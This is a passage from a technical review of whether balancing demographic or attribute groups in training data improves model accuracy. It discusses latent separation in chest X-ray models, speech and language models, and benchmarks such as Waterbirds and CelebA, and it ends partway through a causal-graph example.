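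The remedy is to give both groups the same label rate before varying their shares, as Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues did for age. But the problem returned in their experiment when they increased the number of positive examples and kept the number of negative ones fixed. They point out that this changed both the size of the training set and the prevalence of the disease.

### A penalty on separation

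A correlation cannot show that separation causes sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues also tried to reduce separation directly. They repeated the first stage of training on MIMIC with a penalty for separating side views from front views:

loss = classification loss + λ · distance between the views

For each batch of images, they calculated the average representation of each view, separately for X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs. The distance in the formula is the squared gap between these averages, scaled by how much the representations vary (a squared Mahalanobis distance). This distance was around 100, so they set λ to 0.01 to give the two parts of the loss roughly equal weight. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixes of the two views.

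| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TV between the views | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Slope of balanced accuracy | 0.010 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.794 | 0.737 |

The slope disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but the theorem cannot explain why, because at a TV of 0.87 it still allows any change in accuracy. At that TV, someone could correctly guess the view from the representation at least 93% of the time if the views were equally common. The penalty acts only on the groups' averages, which may be why so much separation remained.

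The effect was also small without the penalty, with a slope of 0.01. For the same attribute, the main experiments gave slopes of 0.001 under last-layer fine-tuning and 0.034 under full fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, the penalty changed the slope from 0.016 to −0.007 and lowered accuracy by more than ten points. The penalty lowered the slope in both versions, but the size of the effect evidently depends on the details of training.

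The penalised model also lost almost six points of accuracy, so the drop in its slope could have other explanations. A model that guessed at random would have a slope of zero whatever its representation, but the penalised model was far from random. If the accuracies in the table are balanced accuracies, it lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and a proportional reduction in the slope would have left 0.008 rather than zero.

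More specifically, the penalty may have removed features that the model needs for one of the views. Fluid around the lungs looks different from the side than from the front, and Alloula and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep the views apart to do well on both. A model without those features could not benefit from extra side views in fine-tuning. Separation would still be part of the explanation, but accuracy would be stable because the model lost useful information, not because it learned something that works for both views. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could weaken a model by the same amount without reducing its separation, for instance by ending the first stage early, and check whether its slope also falls to zero.

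## Group-specific fine-tuning of large pre-trained models

In the experiments above, pre-training and fine-tuning used data from the same collection. In practice, an engineer is more likely to download a large model that someone else trained on other data. Alloula and colleagues therefore repeated their MIMIC experiment with two such chest X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. CheXagent's image network learned from X-rays paired with text, while RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 learned from images alone.

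### Two chest X-ray models

The researchers kept both networks frozen. CheXagent represented each MIMIC image as 1,024 numbers, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 represented it as 768. The researchers then trained a single classification layer on 16,000 of these representations, varying the groups' shares as before. They tested the classifier on MIMIC images that, as far as they know, were in neither network's training data.

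In both models, imaging attributes such as view and scanner type separated the groups most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the training set by view or scanner type raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, but balancing it by sex or race made almost no difference. The correlation between group separation and the sensitivity of accuracy to training-set balance ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

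The researchers also fine-tuned CheXagent with rank-16 adapters. Balancing by view again gained about three points, and balancing by sex gained nothing. The correlation was 0.78, even though they had measured separation before any fine-tuning. This form of the result is the most useful to an engineer, who can make the prediction from the model as downloaded.

Sex was the least separated of these attributes by the averaged TV, even though a linear classifier can identify it almost perfectly from the original RAD-DINO's representations. The averaged TV was the better predictor here of whether balancing would help, since a hospital that had tested for separation with such a classifier would probably have balanced by sex and gained nothing.

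Demographic groups were also further apart in these two models than in the smaller MIMIC model. Alloula and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model has to represent many features that a single diagnosis does not need. But balancing by sex or race still hardly helped, so a given TV does not mean the same thing in every model. TV is safer for ranking attributes within one model than for setting a threshold for all models.

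Differences in disease rates could also explain part of this result. The share of X-rays with fluid around the lungs differs by 24 percentage points between scanner types, 12 between age groups, 10 between views, 8 between white and non-white patients, and 5 between the sexes. Ranking these attributes by separation gives nearly the same order. The exception is view and age, because the views are more separated than the age groups but their disease rates differ slightly less. In the smaller MIMIC model, accuracy after full fine-tuning was much more sensitive to view than to age, which favours separation as the explanation for that pair.

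If the gain of two or three points is an average over both groups, it also implies that the first examples of a view help more than later ones. If each group's accuracy rose in a straight line with its share, the average would be highest at one extreme or the same at every mix, so balancing the data could not produce a peak in the middle. A model may therefore need some images of each view but not equal numbers.

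### Choosing which data to collect

Suppose that a hospital has 2,000 labelled X-rays, can afford to label 5,000 more, and wants to know which patients or images to look for. It could use latent separation as follows:

1. Run the 2,000 X-rays through the downloaded model and save the latent representations.
2. Divide them into images with and without the disease, and divide each set by the attribute of interest, such as view.
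3. Calculate the averaged TV between the two groups for each label, and average the two results.
4. Do the same for random groups of the same sizes, and set aside any attribute whose TV is not clearly higher.
5. Make sure that the new data include plenty of images from both groups for the most separated attributes, and choose the rest for their quality and quantity.
6. Fine-tune the model on a few different mixes to check the prediction.

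The fourth step corrects for the separation that arises by chance, which is large in such a small sample. If 22% of the images show the disease, the TV expected by chance is about 0.34 for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample and about 0.21 for one that makes up half.

With a frozen network, the hospital could skip the measurement and train classifiers on different mixes. Training one layer on saved representations takes little computing and directly shows the sensitivity to the mix. The measurement saves more computing when the hospital fine-tunes a large network. It also helps when the hospital has enough images of a group to compare representations but too few to fill a training set, though the measurement is then noisiest.

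The measurement does not give the best share for each group, and Alloula and colleagues provide no method for finding it. They caution against precise targets such as 35% women and 65% men because confounders, noise and differences in how informative examples are would make them unreliable. The result also applies only to the disease the hospital used in the second step. Men and women could overlap among patients with fluid around the lungs but not among patients with an enlarged heart.

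Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. The findings do not support that. A flat curve does not mean a group's images are worthless, and the hospital still needs images of every group to measure how accurate the model is for each one.

Broad categories can also hide a group that does need more data. Alloula and colleagues compared white patients with everyone else, but note that a flat result for that division does not make ethnicity irrelevant. *FairLLaVA* lists 2,000 MIMIC test cases, including 1,381 from white patients, 427 from Black patients, 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. Black patients made up about 70% of the non-white cases, so a result for all non-white patients would be weak evidence about the 51 Hispanic cases. Alloula and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty,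 repeating the experiment under different conditions and asking medical experts whether the interpretation makes sense.

### Balancing and specialising medical models

Other studies of large or pre-trained models did not measure latent separation, so they can support the hypothesis only indirectly. *FairLLaVA* found that the largest groups did not get the best results. It also tested whether balancing narrowed the gaps between groups in models that write radiology reports. The researchers either resampled or reweighted the MIMIC data to equalise race, age and sex, then used adapters to fine-tune a language model with seven billion parameters. They compared the results with those of LLaVA-Rad, a similar model trained without balancing.

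The table gives the gap between the best and worst group on two scores out of 100. GREEN uses a language model to identify clinically significant errors, and RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and body parts in the generated report match those in the radiologist's report.

| Training | Race gap, GREEN | Race gap, RadGraph-F1 | Age gap, RadGraph-F1 | Overall GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing (LLaVA-Rad) | 8.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 35.8 |
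| Resampling | 15.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 34.6 |
| Reweighting | 5.5 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 24.4 |
| Penalty on demographic information | 10.0 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 34.3 |

Resampling nearly doubled one gap between racial groups but cut a gap between age groups by more than half. Reweighting narrowed all three gaps, but overall quality fell by about a third. Some of these differences may be noise, because each gap compares the two most extreme groups and some groups are very small. Balancing can thus have opposite effects on different attributes. This is consistent with the latent separation hypothesis, but nobody checked whether the age groups were more separated than the racial groups.

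The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method. During fine-tuning, they train a small classifier to predict a patient's race, age and sex from the model's internal representation, and adjust the model to make those predictions less accurate. This resembles the penalty that Alloula and colleagues applied to X-ray views. But the researchers did not vary the groups' shares afterwards, so they did not test whether removing demographic information made the model less sensitive to those shares.

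*Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography* (Hossain and Kshirsagar, 2026) takes specialisation further by fine-tuning a separate model for each group. Hossain and Kshirsagar used overnight recordings of 100 patients, divided into 30-second segments, and trained a network to classify each segment as one of five sleep stages. They first trained it on patients of all kinds, then fine-tuned it on one group at a time, such as men, people over 65 or people with severe sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing). They always tested on patients the network had not seen, and scored the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the human scorer and 1 for perfect agreement.

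The general model had a kappa of 0.589. After fine-tuning, kappa was 0.680 for men, 0.629 for women and between 0.607 and 0.686 for the four levels of apnoea. Hossain and Kshirsagar state that 35 of 37 specialised models beat the general one, but their tables list 35 models, 31 of which beat it.

These comparisons are less informative than they look, because 0.589 is the general model's score on all patients together, and people without apnoea may be easier to score than average with any model. Likewise, the score of 0.521 for the 12 women with severe apnoea does not show that fine-tuning harmed them, because the general model might have done even worse on that group.

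Combining the groups gives a fairer comparison. Weighted by the number of patients, accuracy after fine-tuning is 75.2% when the groups are men and women, 74.5% with three age groups and 75.0% with four levels of apnoea, compared with 70.5% for the general model. Specialisation therefore went along with an improvement, but the improvement was about the same whichever attribute the researchers used. It was slightly smaller when they divided patients into eight groups by both sex and apnoea (74.1% accuracy).

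If a group's own data were the cause, the benefit would probably depend on how much the groups differed. A simpler explanation is that the network benefited from a second round of training at a lower learning rate. That round used only patients the general model had already learned from. The researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning on random groups of the same sizes, which would serve the same purpose as the random splits in Alloula and colleagues' experiments.

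### Gaps that remain after fine-tuning in speech recognition

The best evidence that pre-training can cause gaps between groups comes from speech models. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) examined models pre-trained on unlabelled recordings, before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. Fine-tuning made them more accurate, but the gaps between groups of speakers stayed about the same. The gaps persisted even with training methods designed to change how much information about the speaker the models' representations contained. The researchers conclude that the gaps arise in pre-training and that fairer pre-training deserves more attention. They did not vary each group's share of the fine-tuning data, so balancing it might still have had an effect.

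In *Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough*, researchers fine-tuned two speech models on balanced data, and precision and recall still differed sharply between groups. The models' task was to predict the speaker's gender, ethnicity or economic class, so the groups were also the labels. Because no two groups share a label, latent separation between them is undefined, and the study does not provide the missing test. The researchers also leave open whether the bias came from pre-training or arose during fine-tuning.

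Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error, which could explain why training on a group's own data narrows some performance gaps but not others. They studied how speech models represent phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A model can make systematic errors for a group because it places that group's phonemes in a different part of the latent space, or random errors because that group's phonemes are more spread out. When they trained a phoneme classifier on a single, usually disadvantaged group, performance for that group sometimes improved. The latent separation hypothesis predicts this improvement for systematic errors, since a classifier trained on the group can learn where its phonemes are.

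More data from the group may not fix random errors. Suppose the representation is a single number with a mean of 0 for one phoneme and 2 for another in both groups of speakers, but the standard deviation is 1 in group B and 2 in group A. The best cut-off is 1 for both groups, so a classifier learns the same rule from either. It will be right 84% of the time for group B and 69% for group A, whatever the mix of training data. Yet the total variation distance (TV) between the groups is 0.32 for each phoneme. A high TV can therefore reflect a difference in spread that rebalancing cannot remove. The remedy would be a representation that distinguishes group A's phonemes more clearly.

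### Language models that imitate survey respondents

Researchers have also fine-tuned language models on the answers of particular populations, hoping the models could stand in for those populations in surveys. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on typical German or Mexican answers to 50 questions from the World Values Survey, along with paraphrases of those questions. They then gave the models a respondent's country, age, sex and other characteristics, and asked four other questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust.

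Their score, from 0 to 1, is high only if the model's answers are close to those of each demographic group, the groups differ as much as they do in the real survey, and the groups that differ are the same ones. For each country's data, they compared the models before and after fine-tuning in 48 combinations of model, question and way of eliciting the answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Scores that rose in the target country | Scores that rose elsewhere | Average change in the target country | Average change elsewhere |
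|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 37.5% | 38.0% | −0.021 | −0.019 |
| Mexican answers | 37.5% | 32.3% | −0.010 | −0.035 |

German data were no more useful for imitating Germans than for imitating anyone else. Mexican data had a slight advantage in Mexico, but even there the average score fell. One likely reason is that the training data gave a single typical answer to each question for the whole country. These data cannot teach a model how young Mexicans differ from old ones, and the score depends heavily on such differences.

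A simpler measure gave mixed results. When the models wrote full answers, fine-tuning on Mexican data moved their average answer 0.037 closer to the Mexican average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while fine-tuning on German data moved it 0.087 further from the German average. da Silva and colleagues did not measure how far apart the models' representations of Germans and Mexicans were, so the result cannot confirm or refute the hypothesis. The task also differs from diagnosis. Fluid around the lungs is the same condition in everyone, but the correct answer to a survey question can depend on which population a person belongs to. A group's own data could therefore be necessary even if the model represents the groups similarly.

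In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity, Alignment, and Belief-Action Coherence?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tested balancing more directly. In the original experiment, 929 American adults played robbers who heard an announcement about security at two beaches, estimated where the guards were and decided which beach to rob, if any. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on responses from samples of about 30 to 230 participants. Some samples were random, and others had equal numbers from each ethnic group as far as the data allowed.

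The original model produced only 19 different combinations of beliefs in 929 simulated responses, whereas the human participants gave 340 and each of the six fine-tuned models produced at least 244. Fine-tuning also cut the distance between the model's and the participants' distributions of beliefs by at least half. But balanced samples did not consistently reduce this distance for minority participants, and the match was closest for white participants with either kind of sample.

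This could be a bias inherited from pre-training, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found language models to be closest to Western, educated populations. But the smallest balanced sample had only a handful of people from each ethnic group, so it is a weak test of balance. The measure may also favour white participants. If they were the largest group, as is common in American samples, their measured distribution of beliefs would contain the least random variation, and the distance would be smallest for them even if the model imitated everyone equally well.

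### Fine-tuning in one language and testing in another

Languages would be a natural case for testing the latent separation hypothesis, because developers have to decide how much text to collect in each one. Alloula and colleagues leave that test to future work, but several studies have examined whether languages with similar representations benefit from each other's data.

*Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) found that the representations in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, reflect how 38 Indo-European languages are related, although nobody had taught the model those relationships. The researchers argue that models which place related languages close together should be better at applying what they learn in one language to another. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found evidence for this in translation. The similarity of two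 languages' representations correlated strongly with how much knowledge transferred between them, and training the model to make the representations more similar improved transfer. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, penalizing separation lowered accuracy.

Fine-tuning in a single language can improve performance in others. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned only on English data and tested on English, Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Models that gained more in one language also tended to gain more in the other two. This correlation doesn't show that the gains were equally large. It would be perfect even if every model gained ten times as much in English as in Japanese, in which case Japanese data might still be worth collecting.

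The same researchers tried to predict gains from how similar in meaning the training data were to the test questions. The correlation was only 0.112 and not statistically significant, which shows that a plausible measure of similarity can fail to predict the gains from fine-tuning. The result is not evidence against latent separation, because the researchers compared the texts using a separate language model, BERT, while latent separation has to be measured in the model that the engineer plans to fine-tune.

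Overlapping representations may not be enough for good performance on every group when a model has to write its answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared how a language model represented the same question in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish after fine-tuning in English. The researchers concluded that the model represented the question similarly in all five languages, and that the differences in performance arose mainly when it turned those representations into words. An X-ray classifier chooses between the same two labels for every patient, but a language model needs different words to answer in Turkish than in English. Fine-tuning on Turkish examples could therefore improve its Turkish answers even if it represented Turkish and English questions identically.

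## Benchmarks on which balancing works

The best evidence for rebalancing comes from a few benchmarks in which an irrelevant attribute predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. On these benchmarks, balancing can raise accuracy on the worst group by tens of percentage points, whereas the largest slope in the MIMIC X-ray experiments was 3.4 points. Both results can be right because balancing one of these benchmarks breaks the link between the attribute and the label, while replacing men with women in a set of X-rays usually leaves that link unchanged.

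### Birds and backgrounds

The best-known example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against a forest. In the test set, half of each type appears on each background.

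The table shows the original training set and two ways of balancing it by dropping images.

| Training images | Original | Equal numbers of each background | Equal numbers in all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,221 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 20 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Accuracy from the background alone | 95% | 92% | 50% |

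Balancing the two backgrounds barely helps. A model that used only the background would still be right 92% of the time, and the training set would contain even fewer waterbirds on land as counterexamples. With equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, the background does not predict the type of bird, so using it would not improve the model's accuracy.

In the original training set, a bird on a land background is 62 times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird. A model trained on these images should therefore label a bird in a forest as a waterbird only when the bird's own features are very strong evidence for it. This rule suits the training data but works badly on the test data. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

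These two figures also show that the network's latent representations separate the backgrounds. Accuracy on the same type of bird against its usual background must have been at least 90% for the average to be so high. A gap of 30 points implies that the total variation distance (TV) between that bird type's representations on the two backgrounds is at least 0.3, sampling error aside. Under the latent separation hypothesis, balancing could therefore have a large effect here.

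### A group's share and its link to the label

The link between attribute and label is much stronger in Waterbirds than in most medical data. A water background multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by about 360, while in MIMIC, being over 60 roughly doubles the odds of fluid around the lungs.

Suppose that a hospital's training set is 30% women and that 20% of both sexes have the disease. Sex does not predict the disease, so a model cannot use it as a shortcut, and raising the share of women to 50% does not change that. The extra images could still help if the disease looks different in women. If the disease were more common in men, changing only the share of women would not remove the correlation. The hospital would have to make the disease rate the same in both sexes.

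Waterbirds is also an exception to Rolf and colleagues' scaling law, which implies that discarding other groups' examples cannot help a group. Equalising the four groups discards 95% of the training images, including 3,442 landbirds on land, and can still improve accuracy on the worst group. The model was learning from the discarded images to classify birds by their background. The skin-lesion images with coloured dots, which Rolf and colleagues found were better left out, may have done similar harm.

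### Simple balancing against specialised methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with more elaborate methods on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In these photographs, 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. In CivilComments, toxic comments mention a demographic group more often than other comments do. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

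Each method was tested with 50 combinations of training settings, and each combination was run five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column shows group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a specialised method that keeps increasing the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss during training.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Reweight classes | Reweight groups | Drop images or text to equalise groups | Group DRO |
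|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Group DRO was clearly better than simple balancing only on MultiNLI. Equalising the six groups in that dataset discards about 96% of the data, although only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that act as the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this shortcut is too weak to justify discarding so much data.

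The gains from balancing look small compared with the differences between studies. Ordinary training of the same type of network on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' study and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues'. Much of that difference probably arises because Idrissi and colleagues chose their training settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Knowing the groups was more valuable for choosing a model than for training it, since choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy across the four benchmarks by 15.6 points with ordinary training and by 10.4 points with dropping examples to equalise the groups.

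Part of the gain on CivilComments may have little to do with the link between toxicity and demographic groups. Only 11% of the comments are toxic, so balancing the groups also makes toxic comments far more common in training, which makes the model more likely to label a comment as toxic. Reweighting the two classes, without group information, accounts for 6.2 of the 10.7 points gained by reweighting the groups.

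Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is fast and its results stay stable over long training runs, whereas reweighting can lose its effect once a large network fits all its training examples. They also question whether the benchmarks represent a real problem, since models can do well on them with so little data.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background, then evaluating them on normal images and on birds against a plain grey background.

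A network trained only on birds against their expected backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on normal test images but 94% on images with the background replaced by grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 91.9% and 94.7%. The first network had therefore learned the features of the birds almost as well as the second, but its final classifier gave the background too much weight.

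To correct those weights, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new final classifier on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

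The networks in this table were all pre-trained, but pre-training was not essential. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images that placed an easy digit above a harder picture, such as a car or a truck. Even some networks that relied entirely on the digit had learned enough about the lower picture for a new classifier to use it. The new classifier failed only when the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training and the lower picture was much harder to recognise.

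Alloula and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, yet their largest slope was two percentage points. Freezing the rest of the network therefore cannot explain why balancing is ineffective. More likely, the original final classifier for Waterbirds gave the background a large weight that retraining on balanced data could remove, while a disease classifier gives little weight to sex in the first place.

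Kirichenko and colleagues also trained the new classifiers on images that were not in the network's original training set. For Waterbirds, these included 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the original set. Some of the improvement could come from the new images rather than the balance.

More recent work suggests that balance matters most. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both initial training and retraining, kept the amount of data in each stage constant, and gave the extra data to the networks without retraining too. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the initial training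 data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A network with a retrained last layer performed much like one trained from the start at the ratio used for retraining.

On MultiNLI, again an exception, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the best mix having more examples from the majority groups. So equal group sizes are not always best, even on a benchmark with a known shortcut.

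### Correcting bias from pre-training

The shortcut in Waterbirds comes from the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested whether fine-tuning can also correct biases from pre-training. Fine-tuned models inherited both links between an attribute and the label and biases from a group's under-representation, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss of performance. These results are more encouraging than those from speech recognition, where gaps between speakers survived fine-tuning, although the speech researchers did not try changing the mix of speakers.

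*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from balancing the training data of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. These models can favour one sex overall (representation bias) or connect a sex with particular occupations (association bias). Fine-tuning on balanced data was effective against representation bias but less effective against association bias. Balancing tended to improve image classification but could make the models worse at matching images with text. With better-filtered data and a newer model, balancing slightly improved both: classification accuracy rose from 77% to 77.5%, and the rate of finding a correct caption among the top five rose from 86% to 87%.

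In these experiments, reduced bias meant that the model favoured one sex less. That can happen without the model becoming more accurate on images of either sex, so the results do not directly measure allocation sensitivity.

### Balancing classes when the groups are unknown

Engineers often have labels for the task but not for the groups. They can still balance the classes, for example by training on equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues found that whether this helps depends on which classes contain the rare groups.

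In Waterbirds, equalising the classes means discarding about 70% of the landbirds. This cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the only rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Discarding non-blond people until the classes are equal keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share, so worst-group accuracy improves.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise, dropping some of the larger class and then sampling the smaller class more often to make up the difference. This beat the other class-balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. On CelebA, dropping examples alone was still best. Larger pre-trained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable class-balancing method.

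Balancing can still cause overfitting when group labels are available. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis, reports that worst-group accuracy also collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments when groups were balanced by repetition or reweighting over long training runs. Last-layer retraining seems safer. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on balanced classes could restore worst-group accuracy after a poor choice of balancing method had lowered it in the first stage of training.

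### Demographic balance in deepfake detection

The studies above mostly balance groups to break a known link. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested demographic balance more directly in *Fair Talking-Bench*. Their benchmark contains 2,964 real videos of people talking and 23,712 fake ones, balanced by gender, race and age. They trained four deepfake detectors on either a balanced or an imbalanced set of 4,743 videos, half real and half fake, and tested them all on the same balanced test set.

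The table shows the percentage of fakes that each detector caught when its threshold wrongly flagged 0.1% of real videos. It also shows the gap, in percentage points, between each detector's highest and lowest accuracy across eight groups defined by gender and race.

| Detector | Fakes caught, imbalanced training | Fakes caught, balanced training | Accuracy gap, imbalanced training | Accuracy gap, balanced training |
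|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 87.9% | 98.5% | 2.46 | 2.47 |
| FTCN | 29.4% | 37.0% | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| TALL | 68.0% | 90.0% | 3.53 | 1.24 |
| Adapter | 79.9% | 97.8% | 1.78 | 0.62 |

All four detectors caught more fakes after balanced training. The accuracy gap narrowed for only two, but differences in false alarms between groups shrank for all four. In a smaller experiment with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, Wu and colleagues also matched the number of people and the mix of video generators. The detectors again caught more fakes after balanced training, and this time every measure of disparity improved for every detector.

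This is the strongest recent evidence that demographic balance can help pre-trained models such as Adapter, which builds on CLIP. But the sizes of the gains are uncertain because the test set has only 291 real videos. Since 0.1% of 291 is less than one video, the threshold depends on the few real videos that look most fake. The detectors' AUCs, which use all the videos, rose by only 0.3 to 1 point in the larger experiment.

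Some other results are hard to explain by balance alone. Adapter detected 94.3% of fakes after training on a different imbalanced set of 1,150 videos, and 79.9% after training on the imbalanced set of 4,743. Unless the difference is noise, something other than size and the overall degree of balance must have made the larger set less useful.

The detectors may also have used shortcuts. The real and fake videos in the standard benchmark show different people. When Wu and colleagues tested the detectors on real and fake videos of the same people, AUC fell from over 99% to between 42% and 55%. The detectors had probably learned to use people's identities. If the real and fake videos in the imbalanced training set also had different demographic mixes, the detectors could have used demographic features as another shortcut, and balancing would have worked for the same reason as in Waterbirds. Researchers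 could test this by repeating the experiment with the same demographic mix among real and fake videos at every level of imbalance. Any remaining benefit of balancing would then come from the groups' shares rather than from removing this shortcut.

### From known shortcuts to ordinary imbalance

These benchmarks differ from ordinary data in degree. The odds ratio between the attribute and the label, calculated from the group sizes, is about 360 in Waterbirds, 15 in CelebA, 7 in MultiNLI and 2.3 in CivilComments. In MIMIC, the odds ratio for fluid around the lungs is about 4 for portable scanners and 2 for patients over 60. A hospital that balances its data by scanner type might therefore weaken a real shortcut, but only if it also equalises the disease rates for the two types of scanner.

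Whether to remove the link between scanner type and disease depends on where the model will be used. If doctors keep using portable scanners for the sickest patients, scanner type is useful evidence about a new patient, and removing the link could lower the model's average accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues' method lowered average accuracy on all four benchmarks, in part because they weighted that average by the training mix, in which the shortcut still works. This question doesn't arise for Waterbirds because its designers decided that the background would stop predicting the bird at test time.

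The designers also knew what the shortcut was and could label it in every image. Balancing the pneumothorax classifiers' training set in the same way as Waterbirds would require equal numbers of patients with and without chest drains, among both the sick and the healthy.

A hospital also can't use worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks to work out how many women it needs in its training data. The balancing methods change both the groups' sizes and the link between attribute and label, so the results don't isolate the benefit of a larger share. Measuring that benefit takes an experiment like Larrazabal and colleagues', in which the male and female training sets had equal numbers of cases of each disease.

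## Other explanations, from causal analysis, optimisation theory and simulation

Balancing works on Waterbirds partly because a bird looks the same whichever background the designers pasted it onto. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show that balancing can fail when the label and the attribute are connected in other ways.

### Causal structure

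Schrouff and colleagues describe each task with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For Waterbirds, arrows run from bird type to the bird's pixels and from background type to the background's pixels. Bird type and background type also share a common cause, the designers' choice of how to pair them.

To balance the data, they weight each example by

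P(label) · P(attribute) / P(label, attribute)

which makes the label and the attribute unrelated. They prove that the best model for the balanced data will do equally well however strongly the two are related at test time, if the original data meet two conditions:

- Among examples with the same label, the features that the model should use (the bird's shape) are unrelated to the attribute.
- Among examples with the same attribute, all other features (such as the background) are unrelated to the label and to the features that the model should use.

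They then tested balancing on tasks that meet these conditions and others that do not. In the digit tasks, a network had to tell low digits from high ones in images with red or blue noise at the top. In the review task, a language model had to predict whether readers would find a product review helpful, and the attribute was a nonsense ending on common words. The table shows accuracy on test data in which the attribute did not predict the label.

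| Task and training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, noise colour predicts the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits, balanced, with another shortcut | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, balanced, but the label also affects the colour | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, only the classes balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

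The other shortcut was the position of a green cross, which also predicted the label. Balancing by noise colour did not remove this shortcut, much as balancing X-rays by sex does not stop chest drains from predicting the label.

The task with a worst-group accuracy of zero is harder to understand, but Schrouff and colleagues give a simplified version that is easy to work through. In medical terms, suppose that a model can see only whether an X-ray contains a shadow. Every sick patient has one, and so does every member of group A, sick or healthy. The training set is perfectly balanced:

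| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 25 with a shadow | 25 with a shadow |
| Healthy | 25 with a shadow | 25 without |

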